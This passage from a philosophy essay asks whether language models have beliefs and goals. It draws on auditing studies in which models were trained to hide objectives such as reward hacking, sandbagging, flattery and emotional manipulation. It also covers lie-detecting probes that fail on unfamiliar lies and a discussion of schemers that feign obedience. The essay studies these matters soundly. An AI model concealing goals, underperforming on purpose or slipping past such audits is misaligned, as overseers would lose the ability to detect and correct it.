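Step 4 is a definition, so an eliminativist can accept the whole argument and still say that wanting in this sense isn't really wanting. That reply works for someone who thinks that desire requires conscious experience, or an inner state that Soares's test cannot reveal. Anyone who accepts Stalnaker's definition has to reject it, because on that definition desiring an outcome is just being disposed to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

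### What an eliminativist has to explain

Both eliminativists and their opponents can accept most of the failures in these studies. A model that gives up a claim after twenty turns of argument, misjudges why someone would say something odd, or works no harder for an outcome it ranks highly could still have beliefs and goals. They might be less stable than ours, or affect less of what the model does.

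Eliminativists have more trouble explaining the consistency tests that models pass. They need to explain why one number predicts a capable model's estimates, bets and decisions, including kinds of decision that were not used to fit the formula, and why this works better for more capable models. They also need to explain any cases where agents get round unexpected obstacles and return to their task. If inconsistency were the reason for denying that models have beliefs, the denial would be much more plausible for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5.6 Terra. Eliminativists can still argue that something simpler than belief produces the same pattern, or that the pattern is not enough for belief, but neither argument relies on models being inconsistent.

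## Hard-to-detect properties and what a failure to find them shows

The consistency tests covered beliefs and preferences that researchers had thought to ask about. A model may also have beliefs or goals that researchers haven't asked about, or have looked for and not found. The argument from difficulty of detection is that such states should be treated as absent. How reasonable this is depends on how likely a search was to find them if they existed.

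A property is hard to detect when most observations of a system would look the same whether or not the system had it. The length of a chatbot's answer is easy to detect, since one can count the words. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot has the goal of keeping its users talking. A friendly question at the end of a reply fits that goal, but a chatbot that is merely polite would ask it too, and the goal might not affect the chatbot's behavior until a user tries to leave.

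How hard a property is to detect also depends on the method. A tester who enters random dates into the booking program will probably miss the leap-year bug, but one who enters 29 February will find it at once.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor (an outsider who checks an AI system) gains from more queries, more computing power or a view of the system's internal activity, and found that it depended on the property. Auditors needed more queries to estimate how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people on average, and looking inside added little. In another task, a developer sometimes passed off a classifier's answer to one query as its answer to a different one. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many they collected, but they improved once they saw the scores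 and activations behind the answers.

The last task was to detect lies by four language models. A lie meant a wrong answer, given under an instruction to deceive, about a statement that the model otherwise judged correctly. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a lie above an honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no access to the activations, and 0.92 with only 100 replies and the activations nearest the output. But when the best-equipped probes were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so a method that works well in one setting may miss the same property in another.

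### Three sources of difficulty

Some properties rarely appear in a model's behavior. If a chatbot gives bad advice about only one medicine, a tester may read thousands of its replies without finding the problem. More testing helps, but guessing which medicine to ask about helps far more.

Other properties depend on facts outside the text. Suppose that a chatbot often invents references. The invented references appear in its replies, but each reply may look carefully researched, and a tester who reads only the text cannot know that the references are false, however many replies they read. Checking the references against a library catalogue would expose the habit.

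The hardest cases involve rival hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, as the date goal and the test goal did while the coding agent's test file was locked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is a particular problem with language models. If a dog heads for an unattended sandwich, we can infer what it believes about the sandwich because we are fairly sure that it wants food. With a language model we are often unsure of both the belief and the goal, so we have to infer both from the same behaviour.

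Unlocking the test file would distinguish those two goals, but sometimes no test will distinguish rival attributions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that many similar attributions might give identical predictions in every situation we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. It adds that beliefs are still meaningful in such cases. The ambiguity only limits how precisely we can state what a system believes. For example, a tester might be unable to tell whether a chatbot wants long conversations or frequent ones, but still able to rule out that it wants short, rare ones.

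### When failed tests count against a state

How much should a failed search lower our confidence? Let p be the probability, before any testing, that the model has the state in question. Let s be the probability that one test reveals the state if the model has it. Assume for now that tests are independent and never give a false alarm.

If the model has the state, all n tests fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If it lacks the state, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has the state after n failures is

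p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the probability that the state is present and every test misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the state is absent.

A tester might think there is a 0.5 probability that a chatbot has the goal of keeping users talking. She reads ten ordinary conversations, each with a 5% chance of revealing the goal if the chatbot has it, and sees no sign of it. Since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, the probability falls to 0.60/1.60, or about 0.37. If she had instead tried to end three conversations, each with an 80% chance of revealing the goal, and seen no sign of it, the probability would have fallen to 0.008/1.008, which is under 0.01. She would need to read about 90 ordinary conversations to get below 0.01.

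These figures assume that nothing masks the goal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something, such as a developer's instruction to keep replies short, masks it in every test. The probability that a chatbot with the goal would pass all three good tests is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008, or about 0.31, and the probability that a chatbot that passes them has the goal is about 0.23.

| Chance that one test reveals the goal | Failed tests | Probability of the goal, no mask | Probability of the goal, 30% chance of a mask |
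|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Given the mask, more tests of the same kind are nearly useless. Even infinitely many would leave the probability at 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The tester has to remove the mask or find a test that it doesn't affect.

This weakens the argument from difficulty of detection. Its opening steps, that beliefs and goals are relational and that behaviour shows them only intermittently, are reasons to think that s is small. When s is small, failed tests are only weak evidence that a state is absent. An eliminativist argument from failed searches is therefore stronger if beliefs are easy to detect.

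The formula also shows that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. Whenever s is above zero, a test that finds nothing lowers the probability at least slightly, and a few good tests that find nothing can lower it almost to zero. A test that nobody can carry out, such as the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard found too hard to compute for two mice, leaves p unchanged because it has produced no result.

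### Burden of proof and parsimony

An eliminativist can accept all this and reply that their argument never rested mainly on the search. Anyone who claims that something exists has to provide evidence, and until they do, others may deny it. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with the claim that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars. People could reasonably dismiss that claim even though they couldn't disprove it.

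We are right to deny that there is a teapot in orbit, because what we know about how teapots are made and how objects get into orbit made it very improbable before anyone looked. A goal in a coding agent is less far-fetched. Developers reward language models for completing tasks, and this could plausibly give the models goals, though it may not.

Grzankowski and colleagues would place some of the burden of proof on those who deny that language models have beliefs and desires. They argue that everyday practice gives us a reason to attribute such states to the models, though further evidence can defeat it, and that only more demanding states such as conscious experience call for greater caution. Everyday practice carries some weight, but not much, because it also leads people to credit the blue-minimising robot with a goal that it lacks. The burden of proof only determines who has to produce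 evidence, so a failure to produce it doesn't establish whether a model has these states.

Parsimony is the principle that we should not posit more than we need to explain what we observe. In the formula, it amounts to a low starting probability. Suppose an eliminativist starts with p = 0.1 and sees ten tests fail, each with a 5% chance of detecting the state if the model has it. She ends at about 0.06. She is now 94% sure that the model lacks the state, but she was 90% sure at the outset, so the failed tests have added little. Her case depends on whether something simpler than a belief explains what the model does, which is a fair question that the failed tests don't answer.

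### Verificationism and the super-spartans

Verificationists offer a more radical reply. In the 1920s and 1930s, philosophers of the Vienna Circle and their allies held that a statement about the world has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. On this view, if two chatbots would pass and fail exactly the same tests, saying that one has a certain goal and the other lacks it does not describe a difference between them.

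Verificationism provides the connection between detection and existence that the argument from difficulty of detection depends on. But verificationists who call "the model has such a goal" meaningless must also call its denial meaningless, whereas eliminativists want to say that the denial is true.

The word "could" covers observations that are possible in principle, even if nobody can make them yet. A. J. Ayer, who popularised verificationism in English in 1936, used the example of mountains on the far side of the Moon. Nobody could then go and look, but everybody knew what sort of observation would settle the matter, so Ayer counted the statement that there are mountains there as meaningful. A Soviet spacecraft photographed the far side in 1959. Hard-to-detect goals are usually similar, since a tester can describe a situation or an examination that would reveal them. Verificationism gives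 no reason to reject claims about such goals unless no possible observation would help to detect them.

In the 1960s, Putnam devised a thought experiment that challenges all three replies. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" whose adults feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but have learnt not to wince, cry out or show any other sign of it. In a more extreme version, they never mention pain and deny having any. Putnam was arguing against behaviourism, the view that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Since the story seems coherent, he concluded that pain must be something else.

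Suppose a surgeon visits the extreme super-spartans. Nobody has given her any evidence that they feel pain, and she can explain everything they do without it. If she concludes, from the burden of proof and parsimony, that they feel no pain and operates without anaesthetic, she makes a terrible mistake, because they do feel it.

A verificationist can give a better answer by pointing out that the surgeon could examine the super-spartans' nerves and brains. If she found the same activity as in people who scream, she would have strong evidence of pain. The story refutes the claim that anything that never shows in behaviour is absent, but not the weaker claim that a real difference must be detectable in some way.

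Eliminativists can also point out that the surgeon knows a great deal about other human beings. The super-spartans have the same kind of body as people who plainly feel pain, but no undisputed believer is built like a language model. This difference limits how far the story supports the claim that models *do* have beliefs, but a failure to find beliefs in a model still doesn't show that it has none.

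### Superficialism

Someone might agree with Putnam about pain, which is an experience, but think that belief involves nothing hidden. Schwitzgebel defends a version of this view, which he calls superficialism. On his view, whether something has a certain belief depends entirely on superficial facts about it. Someone could similarly think that human beauty depends only on the shape and colour of the body's surface.

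On his account, belief consists of dispositions to act, reason and have experiences, and these dispositions are the surface. Behaviourists and interpretationists are superficialists too, but they leave conscious experience out of the surface. On their views, a being made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who thinks so, though he grants that such a being is presumably physically impossible. He denies this belief to a being that is built just like us but has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, mock them or think less of people who wear them.

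His main argument is practical. People want to know what their friends believe because they care about what the friends will do, feel and conclude. Suppose Trina believes that dungarees are hideous, and her friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different brain. If we reserved the word "belief" for Trina, we would soon want another word for what the two share, and we would use it far more often.

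Superficialism supports the eliminativist on one point, because it rules out beliefs that have no possible manifestation. On this view, if no circumstance would lead a model to speak, reason or act as though a certain bridge were closed, then the model doesn't believe that the bridge is closed, even if a researcher finds the sentence "the bridge is closed" encoded in its weights. A representationalist might disagree if the encoding had a suitable causal role.

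But the surface includes *potential* behaviour, so a belief can lie entirely on the surface and still rarely appear. A model may have a firm belief about the height of a small town's church tower and show it only to the rare user who asks.

Schwitzgebel thinks we still tend to attribute a belief that stays hidden when the situation calls for it, as long as something excuses the silence, such as paralysis. He mentions Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers", imaginary creatures who are rooted to the ground and think about the weather but can't act. Because he counts experience as part of the surface, he can credit them with beliefs and accept that the super-spartans are in pain. Without an excuse, he says, our intuitions about hidden beliefs collapse or diverge. For a language model, a superficialist would ask whether the right test would bring the belief out and, if not, what prevents it.

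### Searching for objectives that somebody planted

To estimate s, researchers need models known to have a hidden property. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how researchers usually get such models. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, behaviour or piece of knowledge, and a searcher who hasn't been told what it is tries to uncover it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a prominent game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human searchers found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that access made the difference, since a team that could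 examine the model's weights and training data succeeded and the team that could only query the model failed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that deliberately underperform on tests. The searchers could compare a suspect model with a weaker one they knew to be harmless, but not with the other suspects. They were also not allowed to work out which original model the suspect came from, because comparing the two would have helped expose it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that querying the models was not enough to identify the underperformers in that game.

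Human searchers can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 models. They had trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Half of the models learnt their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

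With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Tools for examining the network's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. This fits the view in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) that attempts to find beliefs and desires by examining a model's internals are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

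If a hidden behaviour is about as hard to find as the average one in *AuditBench*, one failed investigation by chat lowers the probability that the model has it from 0.5 to 0.645/1.645, or about 0.39. With the best tool, the probability falls to 0.30. These are modest changes for a search most people would call thorough, and they assume that somebody can tell which of the ten guesses is correct. A second failure would be weaker evidence than the first, because the average combines behaviours the agent nearly always found with some it nearly always missed.

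### How the difficulty varied

Using chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but on one type of model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. When it could also see a list of the concepts active in the network, it noticed several related to regulation, asked the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16. With two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

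One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the target, and none of the tools for inspecting the target's internals helped. It succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations on one type of model and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that has the target write the user's side of a conversation. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried saying the same in its own chats.

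Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, counted how often fourteen of these models displayed their behaviour in ordinary single answers. The rate was over 80% for flattery and about 0.01% for the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. If s is 0.0001, it takes about 46,000 answers without the behaviour to lower the probability that a model has it from 0.5 to 0.01. With the same model, a tester who claims to work at Anthropic and asks for feedback would need only a few answers.

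The agent also failed when it settled on a rival hypothesis. One model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent often mistook it for an ordinary wish to please the user and so missed the behaviour.

Prasanna and colleagues also found a way to make the hidden behaviours easier to detect. They took ordinary answers from each model and trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate them. On average, when asked directly, the original models described their hidden behaviour in about 22% of answers, and the imitators did so in up to 65%. The excitable model's enthusiasm rises over a conversation, which a single answer cannot show. Its imitator was trained only on single answers, yet it described the behaviour in over 80% of its replies, compared with 22.5% for the original.

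Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the behaviour left traces in the answers that readers couldn't see. The gains were much smaller when the imitator was a different, smaller model. Still, the result suggests that a hidden behaviour can constantly affect a model's output while almost never being visible in it.

It also shows why assuming no false alarms is too generous. When pressed to name a hidden goal, a model with none sometimes invented one, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional maker. An imitator of a harmless model gave answers matching one of two planted behaviours in up to 16.5% of cases, while imitators of models that really had those behaviours did so in 100% and 97% of cases. Such an answer therefore multiplies the odds that the behaviour is real by about six. That is good evidence, but someone who initially thought the behaviour very unlikely should remain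 doubtful after a single answer.

### What a planted objective can prove

These games are counterexamples to the principle that what we cannot reliably detect does not exist, so an eliminativist cannot rely on it. The tendency to flatter Anthropic researchers was in the weights even when the agent failed to find it, and the people who had trained the model could elicit it at will.

She might reply that we can't always be sure a model has its documented behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether thirteen *AuditBench* models displayed their documented behaviour when a prompt called for it. To pass, a model had to display the behaviour more than half the time, and clearly more often than an untrained model. Only seven passed. Some searches that failed to find a behaviour may therefore have been correct, or nearly so. However,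 a model that displays a behaviour in 30% of the situations that call for it would also fail this check, even though it has some tendency towards that behaviour.

It is also uncertain how far the success rates apply to goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually, which would make natural goals harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret such test models. The rates are best read as measurements of these searches on these models, and a developer who wants to know s for a different kind of goal will have to measure it again.

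The eliminativist's best reply is that the trainers planted a pattern of output and called it a goal. Becoming more excitable is hardly a goal, and neither is a fondness for compliments. Even the model that encourages attachment, which its trainers describe using the word "wants", was trained on conversations or documents, and that training could have produced more than one internal organisation. But this objection applies equally to behaviour that anyone could spot in the first reply, so it doesn't depend on the property being hard to detect.

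An experiment could help show whether a model that encourages attachment has attachment as a goal or only a habit of warmth. A tester could tell the model that warm, intimate messages have always driven her away, and that she grows attached only to people who are brisk and slightly distant. A model with only the habit would stay warm. If the model became brisk with her, and warm again with a user who preferred warmth, it would be adjusting its behavior to whatever produced attachment. On the dispositional and interpretationist accounts, that would be good evidence that it had the goal.

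## The argument that nothing inside the network is a belief or a goal

Failing to find a belief doesn't show that it is absent. An eliminativist would have a stronger case if she could show that a language model stores what it has learned in a form incompatible with having beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made this kind of argument about people in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*.

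They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. They do not claim that memory does work that way, and they accept that readers who find the conclusion absurd may take the argument as a reason to reject such theories of memory. That response is not available for language models, because a language model is a neural network, not a theory about something else. But one can still check whether it is the kind of network the argument describes.

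### What folk psychology says about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues start from the claim that folk psychology credits beliefs with three features, which they call "propositional modularity":

- Beliefs are separable, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs are meaningful, and what they mean determines what they do. People who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learn that it is snowing there, tend to conclude that the train will be late.
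- Beliefs are individually causal. A belief can lead to one decision and play no part in another.

The third feature, according to Ramsey and colleagues, is folk psychology's assumption that when either of two beliefs could have led a person to a conclusion, there is normally a fact about which of them the person used, even if the answer is both. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying.

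Older theories of memory fit this picture well. Some give each remembered proposition its own node in a diagram, so a theorist can erase the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that does not seem to fit this account. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

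Everything the network had learned was in 68 connection weights and five other numbers called biases. Many of these numbers contribute to every answer, and each one helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur", and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition affected a particular answer.

They trained a second network in the same way but added one sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a diagram with one node per proposition, the addition would be easy to find. The two networks, however, differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. One could train many more networks to store the information that dogs have fur, each as different from the others as these two, and a theorist who described their weights would find nothing common to them all. Folk psychology,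 by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters for predicting what they will do.

Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. Beliefs are separable, meaningful and individually causal states.
2. A language model stores everything it has learned across the same weights, and no separable part of it stands for any one proposition.
3. So nothing in a language model is a belief.
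4. So language models have no beliefs.

Even if the first three steps were right, somebody could say that beliefs exist and folk psychology was only mistaken about what they are like, as physicists once were about light. Ramsey and colleagues take this possibility seriously. In other cases the thing itself was rejected, as when chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance they once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding whether a mistaken theory was wrong about real things or about things that don't exist. They call it a judgement about how deeply the old theory's objects differ from anything in the new one.

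### Whether shared weights rule out separate beliefs

Step 2 makes two claims, and the second doesn't follow from the first. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence around a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking, but someone who understood the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues discuss this comparison and concede that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if networks like theirs had a hidden encoding of this sort. They reply that critics have to show that such an encoding is likely, not just possible.

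A small example shows how a network could have one. Suppose a network has two inputs and one output, which it computes by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. An output of 1 means an animal lays eggs, and 0 means it doesn't. The code for a trout is (1, 2) and the code for a platypus is (2, −1). With weights of (0.2, 0.4), the network outputs 1 for the trout and 0 for the platypus. To teach it that platypuses lay eggs, we add (0.4, −0.2) to the weights, which makes them (0.6, 0.2). The output for the platypus is now 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1, and the output for the trout is still 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.

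Both weights have changed, and each contributes to both answers. Someone who compared the weights before and after would see only widespread differences, as Ramsey and colleagues did. Yet the addition is separable, since subtracting (0.4, −0.2) would remove only the information about platypuses. It is also active only on some occasions, contributing 1 to the answer about the platypus and 0 to the answer about the trout.

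The separation is perfect here because the two codes are at right angles. A large network stores far more facts than it can keep perfectly separate, so changing one will usually disturb some others. The size of this effect has to be measured, because looking at the weights isn't enough to determine it.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reports that Forster and Saidel described a simple network of this kind, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network. Her own, more general objection is that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for assuming that the representation of a proposition can be a cause only if it is a discrete part of the network. Things often have effects even though they are not units in the science of the level below. For example, a traffic jam makes people late for work, although there are no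 laws of mechanics about traffic jams.

Egan also points out that human beliefs are not perfectly separable. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. So it would be unfair to demand that we be able to change one belief in a language model without affecting any others.

Critics also suggested that the 1990 network's beliefs were its patterns of activity. When the network processed "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produced other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a pattern disappears when the network processes another sentence, whereas beliefs last. The network's disposition to produce a pattern does last, but they say these dispositions can't be separated from one another, so one can't be active while another is idle.

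Egan sees no reason why lasting beliefs and beliefs in use must be the same kind of state. Theories that treat beliefs as stored sentences don't make them the same kind either, because nobody could store a separate sentence for everything they believe. Goldstein and Levinstein draw the distinction for language models by placing lasting representations in the weights and current ones in the activations. The belief that Paris is the capital of France would then be in the weights, and the network would be using it when a question about embassies produces certain activations.

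### How researchers find a representation and test it

Activations are easier to study than weights, because a researcher can watch them change with the input. The usual tool is a probe. The researcher runs many inputs through the network and records the activations at one layer, which form a long list of numbers h. She labels each input with the property she is interested in, such as whether a sentence is plural, and trains a classifier to predict the label from h alone. In the simplest case the classifier computes

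p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network as it was. If the probe then does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues described in 2023. Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained the model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", and never gave it the rules or showed it a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, probes used its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model hadn't memorised its games, because it did equally well on games that began with an opening move excluded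 from its training data.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe, which was trained on correctly labelled boards, might be working out the position itself. To test this, researchers edited the part of h that the probe relied on for a certain square, so that the probe's output changed from black to white, and let the network continue. If the network had only been storing the list of moves, the edit should have made no sensible difference. Instead, the model's predicted next moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach.

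Something in Othello-GPT therefore represents the colour of a particular square, can be altered, and affects what the model does next. This is very close to what Ramsey and colleagues said such networks lack. However, the representation lasts only as long as the position does, and representing the colour of one square is far from having a belief about the world.

Later researchers, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, suggested that the model works out its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. According to Friedman and Duede, the results also depend heavily on whether researchers probe for black and white or for "mine" and "yours". The model may represent the board in terms that the first researchers did not think to use.

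### Larger models

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but researchers have since used similar methods on models that people use for everyday work. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the steps between particular prompts and the model's replies. Before writing a line of verse, the model activated features for rhyming words that could end it. The same features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the model turned the concept into words. The model also answered some questions by combining facts stored separately.

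This last result matters most for the 1990 argument. If a model stores two facts separately and combines them to reach an answer, one can ask which facts it used, as one can with Clouseau. A researcher could suppress the feature for one fact and see whether the answer changed.

To make the steps readable, researchers replace parts of the network with simpler components trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active units. Friedman and Duede explain that the resulting map describes the original network only to the extent that the replacement behaves the same way for the same reasons. The model is also much older than the GPT-5.6 models in the consistency tests.

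A probe can find only what the researcher has decided to look for. Some newer methods avoid this limitation. One splits a network's activations into thousands of recurring features without labels, and in Claude 3 Sonnet it found features for particular people and places, errors in code, and deception. Researchers could steer the model by turning these features up or down. Another method, from 2026, trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Goldstein and Levinstein report that these "activation oracles" could reveal undesirable behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced.

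Other results are less favourable. Some models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A". If the same happened with Paris, a model might complete "The capital of France is" correctly but be unable to say which country Paris is the capital of. The model might still contain a separable state, but describing that state's content as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France would be misleading. Another study found that models could do well on standard tests of navigation and logic puzzles even though their internal maps of the task were only partly coherent.

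Goldstein and Levinstein compare findings like these with five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. These are that an inner state carries information, affects behaviour, takes part in something like ordinary reasoning, shares the structure of what it represents, and results from a process of selection such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five to a significant degree and conclude that there is strong evidence that the models represent the world.

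They remain agnostic about whether models have beliefs and desires, because models' sensitivity to wording casts doubt on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that such states require. They suggest two answers to this worry. Each session might involve a different agent, so that the agent playing chess in one session wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent is writing in a different session. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation.

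Smolin and Wilder's results make the worry less pressing for belief, since the strongest models' estimates stayed stable across very different questions. The results don't reduce the worry about goals, because every question called for a single decision.

### Whether a probe that finds truth has found a belief

Researchers have looked for beliefs by searching for an internal marker of the statements a network takes to be true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and presented it as a way of telling when a model is lying. Friedman and Duede report that Levinstein and Herrmann then tested classifiers of this kind on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of Italy", and found that their success did not carry over, which means the classifiers were not detecting truth in general.

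Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They found two relevant directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose a classifier's score, which should be positive for true statements, is

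t + 2tn.

The score is 3t for plain statements, so the classifier labels them all correctly, but it is −t for negated ones, so the classifier gets them all wrong. A researcher who trained and tested it only on plain statements would see no sign of the problem.

Using both directions helps, and Friedman and Duede cite other work in which changing the activations made a large model treat a false statement as true. But the general difficulty remains. Goyal and colleagues tested lie-detecting probes in 2026 and found them nearly perfect on familiar kinds of lie but much worse on new ones.

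These failures undermine the claim that researchers have already found a model's beliefs. They don't show that the models have no beliefs, because other classifiers may do better with the same activations.

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an inner state should meet to count as a belief. The table gives each condition with a possible test for the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

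| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States of this kind are mostly true where we would expect the system to know | The probe classifies true statements about well-known capitals as true |
| Coherence | The states fit together | When the probe classifies the Paris statement as true, it classifies "Lyon is the capital of France" as false |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state appears across subjects | The same probe also works for medicine and sport |
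| Use | The states guide what the system does | Editing the activations changes the model's advice about where to find an embassy |

These conditions are demanding but not unreasonable. The early lie detectors failed the coherence condition, which requires a statement and its negation to get opposite verdicts. Use is the hardest condition to establish. Friedman and Duede note that Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence on it as unclear, and there is no consensus on whether any model meets all four conditions.

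Friedman and Duede doubt that even a probe that met these conditions would be enough. One worry is that truth tends to go together with other properties. Most true statements in a researcher's data set are also ones that experts accept, so a probe might be tracking what experts accept rather than truth. The researcher could separate the two by including truths that experts once denied, but there will always be another property that nobody thought of.

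Friedman and Duede worry mainly about states that resemble belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and reason from that while preparing his defence, without believing it. Like beliefs, the things a person accepts guide conduct and have to be somewhat consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on one set of sentences can't reveal this difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal tools with tests of how a model behaves in many settings, with different evidence and stakes.

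Smolin and Wilder's tests partly did this by varying how serious a mistake would be. If the models had only been accepting a claim for the purpose at hand, their estimates would probably have shifted with the stakes, but for the most capable models a single estimate was enough at every level. The stakes were imaginary, though, and a model might behave differently in an agent that could spend real money.

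None of this helps the eliminativist much. Acceptance is itself a state with content that guides action, so anyone who says that models accept things without believing them has given up the claim that networks contain no such states. Evidence against beliefs also has to be grounded in behaviour. If a researcher found no truth direction in a model that reasoned well about French geography, she would have good reason to suspect that her probe was at fault.

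### Goals without a goal slot

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a parallel argument about goals. It responds to the fear that training will produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to be obedient while pursuing their own hidden goals. Some discussions of scheming describe an AI system as an engine for achieving goals, with a separate slot that holds the current goal. If you changed the goal in the slot, the engine would immediately start working towards the new one.

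Belrose and Pope think that training is unlikely to produce anything like this. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. An engine that could serve any goal would also have to store much information that is useless for its current one. They think an AI system learns many tendencies, each triggered by particular contexts, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal if that summarises it well. They call this view goal reductionism and write that there is "no true underlying goal that an AI has".

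Belrose and Pope add that finding an objective inside a system might not tell us what the system is trying to do. In their example, a hospital's planning program uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. The objective is explicit and located in an identifiable component. But they expect that if the program searched through enough plans, it would choose one that exploited the classifier's quirks, such as a plan to keep cleaning the room and never operate, rather than an inventive way to keep the hospital out of court. If they are right, a system can contain a component labelled "objective" without having the corresponding goal.

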